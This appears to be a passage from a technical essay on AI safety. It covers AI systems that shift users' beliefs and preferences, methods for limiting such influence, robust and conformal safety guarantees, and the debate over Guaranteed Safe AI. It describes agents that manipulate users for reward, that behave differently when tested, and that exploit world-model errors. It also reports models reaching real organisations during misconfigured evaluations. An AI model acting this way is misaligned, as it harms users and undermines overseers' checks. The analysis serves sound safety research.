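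$$\frac{\lambda b}{1 - \lambda} = \frac{0.9 \times 1}{0.1} = 9 \text{ points}.$$

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) studies a loop in which a biased AI system alters what people say to each other and the bias grows as they form opinions together. Testing how much a chatbot can persuade one person would miss most of this effect.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a longer loop through training. Models learn people's beliefs from data, repeat them to users with added confidence, and later train on what those users write. The paper hypothesizes that a population will eventually settle on false beliefs that are hard to dislodge. It supports this with simulations in which language models play the people, and with what it calls the first real-world evidence of such a loop. It measures lock-in by the loss of diversity in people's ideas. This is a reasonable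 warning sign, but it doesn't show that the shared belief is false, because opinions can also converge when people have found the right answer.

Users also change the views that models express. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety, and Grok 4's political views shifted by 27.2% after it read texts from the other side. The models' parameters stayed the same, so the change came from their context. A tester who questions a model at the start of a conversation may learn little about the views it will express an hour later.

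Personalisation connects these loops to a company's interests. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), which favours personalised models, warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts users towards commercially or politically useful preferences and then appears to serve their wishes. The paper argues that this could happen but does not measure it. It does identify a serious problem with using satisfaction as a test, since users would be satisfied whether the system had adapted to them or they had adapted to it.

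### Limiting the influence

The simplest response is to shorten the agent's horizon. Converting Bob lowers reward by 110 on the first step, since he gives −100 instead of 10, and raises it by 90 on every later step, so it increases total reward only if the horizon is at least three steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for real-time reward when there are two cognitive states and the change is permanent. If the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than any available without it, influence is optimal for every sufficiently long horizon. A shorter horizon also rules out methods that take many steps.

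But an agent with a short horizon can overlook the drawbacks of influence as well as its benefits. Clickbait gets more clicks at first but later makes readers distrust the service, so a recommender that looks one step ahead always chooses it, while one that looks further ahead mostly doesn't. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. No horizon is safe for both Bob and the clickbait reader, and the game against a past self shows that an agent may not keep to the horizon its designer sets.

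Designers can also penalise the agent for moving people away from how they would have developed without it. A penalty of 90 for each step that Bob spends as a believer removes the incentive to convert him, however long the run. This approach requires a baseline, and some systems have no obvious one. A news feed could default to the newest articles, the most popular ones or an empty page, and each would affect readers differently. Tutors and therapy chatbots are meant to change people, so a strong penalty would make them useless.

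A designer could instead use the natural-shifts objective, which rates actions by the preferences the person would have had anyway, so the agent can't gain by changing them. The agent's actions can still change preferences as a side effect, as with Derek. Krueger and colleagues regard this objective as better in many cases than rewarding an agent for keeping preferences fixed, because people should be able to change their minds when they hear a good argument. But the designer has to predict how each person's preferences would have developed without the system, which nobody can observe.

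### Which changes are legitimate

Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which gives her energy, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. When energised, she rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she gives the same ratings for times when she would be tired.

These numbers and the transitions are identical to Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone. But any objective that uses only the states, transitions and ratings must give the same result in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. A penalty large enough to protect Bob also stops the trainer from nudging Diana.

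The model may leave out relevant facts, such as whether the conspiracy theories are false or whether Diana can switch the trainer off. A designer could distinguish the cases by adding these facts to the state, which is a good objection to the claim that no mathematical description could separate them. But the designer still has to decide that deception matters and that an off switch makes a nudge acceptable, and the transition probabilities don't settle either question.

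The missing information could also come from the people themselves. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions rate changes from one reward function to another, so that Bob could say he doesn't want to become a believer and Diana could say she wants to become someone who exercises. People would then rank the ways they might develop over time. This respects their autonomy better than letting a designer choose, but their rankings may change. Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that and order a burger. The assistant still has to decide whether her earlier or later preference has authority. If it has soothed her worries about her health in the meantime, it has partly caused the change in her ranking.

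Dobbe and colleagues distinguish *normative uncertainty*, where the agent doesn't yet know something about people's values but could learn it, from *normative indeterminacy*, where there is no standard or consensus to learn. More data can show how each version of Bob would rate a conspiracy theory, but not which version's rating should count. They regard this choice as political, like the choice of what counts as safe. Developers should therefore give the people affected ways to object to a system's specification and have it changed, and treat dissent as information about what is wrong with the specification.

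This seems right for systems that influence many people. The company that picks the objective may earn more from believers than from sceptics, so it shouldn't be the only judge of whether converting sceptics is acceptable. But people may debate the system through the same assistants that shift their opinions, and deliberation doesn't give an engineer a formula. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends and students whose preferences are changing, even without an agreed theory of how to do it. If inaction is the only option acceptable to every version of the user, they suggest asking whether anyone should build the system at all.

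## When the world model is wrong or too large to compute with

The certificate for the cooling plant proves that the sensor-following controller breaks the plant within three steps less than 1% of the time. The proof assumes that a hot plant fails with probability 0.1 on each fast step. If the true probability is 0.3, the controller exceeds the 1% limit. The probability that the plant is hot while the controller's memory holds a false "ok" is 2% after one step and 2.48% after two, so the controller breaks the plant with probability 0.3 × (2% + 2.48%), or 1.34%.

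The arithmetic in the proof is still correct, but one of its conditions no longer holds. The certificate's value must rise by at most 0.00314 on average in any step, but from the pair (H, ok) it now rises by an average of 0.199, because the plant fails three times as often from there. Any proof of this kind applies to the world only if its world model is right.

Errors like this are easy to make. An engineer who runs ten hot plants fast for one step and sees one fail would estimate the probability of failure at 0.1. If the true probability were 0.3, a test of ten plants would still produce one failure or none 15% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the probability, given one failure in ten, runs from 0.003 to 0.45.

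Besides having wrong probabilities, the model may leave out a state or an action. For example, it has no state for a coolant leak, after which running slow would no longer cool the plant. Its definition of harm may also be wrong. Its only failure state is a broken plant, but a plant that stays normal may still release warm water that kills the fish in a river.

### Planning for the worst probabilities

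If the engineer knows only that the probability of failure lies between 0.1 and 0.3, the controller can plan for the whole range. A *robust MDP* has a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible transition rules, called the uncertainty set, where an ordinary MDP has one rule. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, relates the problem to a game between two players. The controller chooses a policy, and an imaginary opponent then chooses the rule in $\mathcal{P}$ that gives the lowest expected return:

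$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} E_{\pi, P}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

This problem is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, even convex ones, as *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes. Researchers therefore usually assume *rectangularity*, which lets the opponent choose the probabilities for each state, or each state and action, independently of the others. If the choice is separate for each state and action, the Bellman recursion works again, with a minimum inside it:

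$$V_n(x) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{x,a}} \Big[ r(x,a) + \gamma \sum_{x'} p(x')\, V_{n-1}(x') \Big].$$

Suppose a controller can see the plant's state, the plant is hot, and three steps remain. If the probability of failure is 0.1, running fast gives an expected output of 5.42 units and running slow gives 4.90. If the probability can be as high as 0.3, the worst-case values are 4.38 for running fast and 4.70 for running slow, so the robust controller runs slow to cool the plant. If the probability is actually 0.1, this caution lowers expected output by 0.52 units.

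Rectangularity can also exaggerate the danger. Suppose the plant contains one of two coolants, and nobody knows which. With coolant A, a normal plant that runs fast heats up with probability 0.2, and a hot one fails with probability 0.3. With coolant B, these probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1. Two fast steps therefore break a normal plant 6% of the time with A and 4% with B. A rectangular set allows the opponent to combine the 0.4 with the 0.3, which gives 12%, although neither coolant has both of these probabilities. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) makes this criticism in general terms and proposes a model in which a few underlying factors, like the type of coolant, determine all the probabilities together.

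Thinking in ranges also shows how precise a model has to be. The sensor-following controller meets its 1% limit for any failure probability up to about 0.22, so the engineer only needs good evidence that the probability is below that, which the test with ten plants doesn't provide.

### Error bands from recorded runs

Someone still has to supply the uncertainty set. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) obtain something similar from data in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, without assuming anything about the form of the true dynamics. They train a neural network to predict the next state from the current state and action, and chain its predictions to forecast a whole run. They then record 1,000 runs of the policy and measure how far the actual states are from the forecasts.

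A statistical method called *conformal prediction* turns these errors into a band around each forecast. If 90% of the recorded runs stay within the band, a new run under the same conditions has about a 90% chance of staying within it too (the exact method includes a small correction for sample size). *Reachability analysis* then checks whether any state inside the band is unsafe.

Finally, they check the bands for $N$ new starting states. If a share $v$ of these pass, their theorem gives

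$$\Pr(\text{safe for } K \text{ steps}) \ge \left(v - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}\right)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta),$$

where $\alpha$ is the chance that a run leaves its band and $\delta$ allows for an unlucky sample of starting states.

They tested the method in seven simulated settings, including lane keeping and drone flight. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart, five earlier methods gave no useful guarantee beyond 20 steps, while theirs gave one for 50 steps or more. Each step lasts a twentieth of a second, so the guarantee covers about two and a half seconds. In the drone tests, two of the earlier methods gave guarantees for similarly long periods, but only because their drones had learned to stay almost still.

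The guarantees are also weaker than a regulator would want. With the values in the experiments ($\alpha$ = 10%, $\delta$ = 5% and $N$ = 2,000), the bound can't exceed 83%, even if every starting state passes. Reducing $\alpha$ and $\delta$ to 0.1% could raise the bound to 99%, but about 60,000 starting states would then have to pass, and wider bands would make passing harder.

The theorem also has a minor flaw. It assumes that the band is reliable for every starting state, whereas conformal prediction ordinarily guarantees reliability only on average over starting states. A version that needs only the average guarantee subtracts $\alpha$ instead of multiplying by $1-\alpha$, which lowers the maximum from 82.9% to 82.6%. The method also assumes perfect observation of the state, a bigger limitation that Ma and colleagues acknowledge, so it doesn't apply to the cooling plant's controller, which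 has a noisy sensor.

### What the model leaves out

Neither method accounts for states missing from the model. Every transition rule in a robust MDP's uncertainty set uses the same list of states, so a leak that isn't on the list has probability zero under all of them. The worst case over the set therefore covers only the states that the engineer thought to include.

Conformal prediction does somewhat better, because any leaks that affected the recorded variables during the recorded runs would widen the bands even if nobody had modelled them. But a rare leak would probably not happen in any of the 1,000 runs. The method also can't detect harm to something nobody measured, such as the fish.

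The environment can also change after the recordings are made. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that has driven a million miles safely. If human drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them, the record may no longer predict the car's safety, because the car's presence has changed the probabilities that the engineers measured.

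A world model can also omit states outside an assumed boundary. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The environment was assumed to end at the edge of the test but extended beyond it. Even a valid proof that an agent could do no harm inside the assumed boundary would not have protected anyone outside it. The boundary therefore needs to be checked separately from the agent's behaviour within it.

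Minai (2025) argues in *Bounded Alignment* that designers will never anticipate every situation a generally intelligent agent may meet, because the agent and its environment are complex dynamical systems that change each other. Minai concludes that we should expect only behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone, as we do from people and trained animals. The premise is plausible, but this standard is too low for some uses. If an agent takes a million actions a day and 99.99% of them are acceptable, it still takes 100 unacceptable ones, any of which may be impossible to undo.

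### Mistakes an agent can make only once

An agent can correct many errors in its model by trying an action, seeing the result and updating its estimates. This doesn't work for a *catastrophic outcome*, which *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) defines as a state from which the system can't return to any of the desired states. The failed plant is an example. A controller that estimated the probability of failure from its own history would put it at zero until the plant failed, when it would be too late to use a better estimate.

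A cleverer learning rule cannot avoid this. Suppose an agent has two buttons, one fatal and the other very useful, and it cannot tell which is which before pressing one. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the agent presses A first and $p_B$ the probability that it presses B first. The agent dies with probability at least $p_A$ if A is fatal, and at least $p_B$ if B is. The two probabilities add up to the chance that it ever presses a button, so in one of the two cases its risk of death is at least half that chance. The agent can avoid the risk in both cases only by never pressing either button, which means giving up the useful one.

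The agent therefore needs knowledge from elsewhere. Engineers can break ten test plants to learn about the eleventh, or a person who knows which button is fatal can tell the agent. But engineers have no spare copies of a city's power grid or a river to test. They can use a simulator instead, but it is another world model and may have the same errors. Even avoiding every unfamiliar action requires a default known to be safe. For the cooling plant, running slow is a safe default only if the coolant doesn't leak.

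### Correct models that are too hard to solve

Even a perfect model may be too hard to plan with. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that deciding whether any policy for a finite-horizon POMDP achieves a given expected return is *PSPACE-complete*, even if the horizon is shorter than the number of states. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long this takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. The same decision for an MDP takes only polynomial time, but most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that no algorithm solves all cases of a PSPACE-complete problem in polynomial time.

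Hidden states make planning much harder, as the number of possible policies for the cooling plant shows. With two possible readings, a deterministic three-step plan specifies 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 actions, one for each possible sequence of readings so far. The plant has two speeds, so there are $2^7 = 128$ such plans. A ten-step plan specifies 1,023 actions, which gives about $10^{308}$ plans. Planning over beliefs avoids listing them all, but the theorem suggests that no shortcut works for every POMDP.

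The infinite-horizon problem is harder. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that it is *undecidable* whether a POMDP has a policy whose chance of success exceeds a given threshold, so no program can answer the question correctly for every POMDP, however long it runs. Their result also covers policies that must avoid bad states, which is the form many safety requirements take.

Discounting makes an approximate answer possible. If rewards are at most 2 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, everything after step 73 adds less than 0.01 to the return, so the planner can stop there. A requirement to avoid failure forever generally has no such cut-off, because a failure at step 1,000 counts as much as one at step 10.

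These theorems are about the hardest cases, and they don't rule out solving a small POMDP like the cooling plant. They also concern finding a policy or deciding whether one exists. Checking a given controller with a small memory is much easier, because the controller and the plant together form a Markov chain. An engineer can therefore let an untrusted program search for a controller and then check the one it finds, as long as the chain's transition table isn't too large.

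Similar remarks apply to impossibility results about programs. Brcic and Yampolskiy include Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. They conclude that such results rule out 100% guarantees of security. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, responds to this kind of objection in a debate under the post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He replies that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary programs, because they can design systems that are easy to verify. This is a good reply for a controller, but a weaker one for a large neural network, which is much closer to an arbitrary program.

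Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, not just practical. One argument is that when a system checks the meaning of its own output, even simplified versions of the task are NP-complete. Most experts believe that no efficient method solves every instance of an NP-complete problem, but engineers regularly solve large instances, so this result doesn't rule out useful checks in particular cases.

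### Coarser models

When a table is too large, the modeller can merge states, which is called *abstraction*. This makes the calculation smaller but less precise. How the modeller treats the differences between the merged states determines whether the result is still safe to rely on.

Suppose we merge "normal" and "hot" into one state, "working". A *sound* abstraction has to allow for everything the detailed plant could do. A working plant that runs fast fails with probability 0 if it is normal and 0.1 if it is hot, so the abstract model must include every probability between 0 and 0.1. If the controller always runs fast, the abstract model gives an upper bound of 27% on the probability of failure within three steps. The true probability is 5.4%. The bound is correct, but we can't use the model to certify the sensor-following controller either, even though its true probability of failure is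 0.45%.

Suppose the modeller instead uses an average from past operation, when the plant was hot on one fast step in ten, and gives "working" a failure probability of 1% per fast step. The model then predicts that a plant that always runs fast has a 9.6% chance of breaking within ten steps. The true figure is 41%. The 1% average was accurate under the old controller, but it is much too low for one that always runs fast, because the plant is then hot much more often.

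Sound abstraction therefore produces errors only on the side of caution, but too much caution can make a model useless. Much of the disagreement about formal guarantees for AI is over whether anyone can build models of the real world that are both sound and precise enough to use.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues believe that this is possible in enough cases to matter. They propose that AI systems in safety-critical uses come with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts:

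- a *world model*, which describes how the system's outputs affect the world and how uncertain those effects are
- a *safety specification*, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof or a bound showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For the cooling plant, these are the probability tables, the requirement that the chance of failure within three steps be at most 1%, and the program that checks the certificate.

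"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks types of world model, specification and verifier by how much safety each would provide if it worked. World models range from none at all, through trained simulators that nobody can inspect, to models that experts have fully audited or that have been proved to be sound abstractions of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete account of everything people want. Verifiers range from ad hoc tests to proofs short enough for people to read. A project can mix these levels, for example by using a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of its users.

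They argue mainly that testing can't rule out failures that no test triggered, especially if a system behaves differently when tested. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the rate to under 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports investing in theory, but an AI, unlike a bridge, can search for conditions its designers failed to consider.

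Proponents of verifying AI systems against a world model give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, and the verifier can take this into account. Second, an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated plans against humanity would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

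The last reply is convincing, since tests also assume that the future will resemble the test. The reply about dangerous AI is weaker, because the system's model might be inside a network that nobody can read, and a system can cause great harm without being able to predict all the consequences of its actions. A safety guarantee has to cover the consequences that the system can't predict, too.

They illustrate the reply about uncertainty with a simple formula. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in the real world over $n$ steps with probability at least

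$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

With $\epsilon$ = 0.1%, this is 99.7% for three steps but 37% for 1,000. To keep it above 99% for 1,000 steps, the model can be wrong at most about once in 100,000 steps.

The formula requires $\epsilon$ to hold for the actions the agent chooses, and a capable planner may choose exactly the actions the model is wrong about. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is dangerous but looks safe and very productive in the model. An engineer who checks one random plan will probably find nothing wrong. But an agent that searches 5,000 independent plans has a 99% chance of finding at least one of these dangerous plans, and will prefer it because it looks so productive. Dalrymple and colleagues raise the same concern about specifications. A measurable stand-in for harm may work well in normal situations and fail once a system optimises against it.

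### The critics and the replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that formal proofs need a complete set of symbolic rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like one. Even with such rules, it would be very hard to measure the starting conditions accurately enough for a strong guarantee. Omohundro replies that known physics already covers everything in ordinary experience. But engineers rarely derive the behaviour of materials from fundamental physics. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that perfect physics wouldn't be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic, for example, also depends on facts about human cells.

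The dispute is partly about how strong the guarantees are meant to be. Martinez Suñe answers Dickson that the approach doesn't depend on proving a failure rate of 0%, since the specification can include probabilities of harm. Nora Ammann, another co-author, adds in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a model has to be accurate but not exact. A model that only puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature. Such bounds can be useful. For the cooling plant, a failure probability "below 0.22" is enough to prove that the controller meets the 1% limit.

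Useful claims of this kind are much harder to find about people. A commenter on Ammann's post asks how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests that a model could allow a set of possible behaviours for each person. But if the set includes every way a person might react to a message, almost any message could lead to harm, so the verifier has to block almost all messages. If the set is smaller, someone has to justify leaving out the other reactions, which requires the knowledge of psychology that the method was supposed to do without.

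Harm to distant systems raises a similar problem. One participant in the debate under Dickson's post accepts that a program can carry a proof that it will, for example, never run two motors in opposite directions. But suppose the program sends ordinary requests across the internet that trigger an unknown bug in someone else's server. To rule this out, the proof would have to cover every system the program might affect. The designer could restrict the program to systems in the model, but then it couldn't do much of what people want from a general-purpose agent.

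Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, applies the objection to biology, arguing that proving a piece of DNA harmless to people would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replies that nobody proposed such a proof. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and a *gatekeeper*, a simple trusted program, would stop the synthesis machine from making anything else. An AI could submit any design with a proof that the design met the specification, and the gatekeeper would only have to check the proof.

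This seems the most promising use of the approach because it makes the formal problem small enough to solve. The proof shows that the machine makes only sequences on the list, but the board still has to decide which sequences are biologically safe, and it may be wrong.

A guarantee depends on the world model, so monitoring a system as it runs is useful even when we have one. A monitor can compare observations with the model's predictions and switch to a simpler backup system when the two disagree. For the cooling plant, a monitor could detect that running slow had stopped lowering the temperature, although it would then need a backup that works without coolant. A critic who attended the workshop where the approach's proponents drafted the 2024 paper calls the approach "vaporware" in a comment on Ammann's post, and says that monitoring would be pointless if we believed we had a guarantee.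 The second complaint is mistaken because the guarantee assumes that the model is right, and monitoring tests that assumption.

The complaint about missing evidence was fair when the critic made it in early 2025. A defender replied that the approach was less than two years old and that the projects it had inspired should serve as tests, but agreed that there were no compelling demonstrations yet. Some of these projects had funding from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which runs a programme called Safeguarded AI and employed Dalrymple when the 2024 paper appeared. Omohundro expects AI systems to make it easy to prove theorems and produce verified software. That would help with the verifier, but even a perfect theorem prover would have accepted the cooling plant's certificate, which contained the wrong failure probability.
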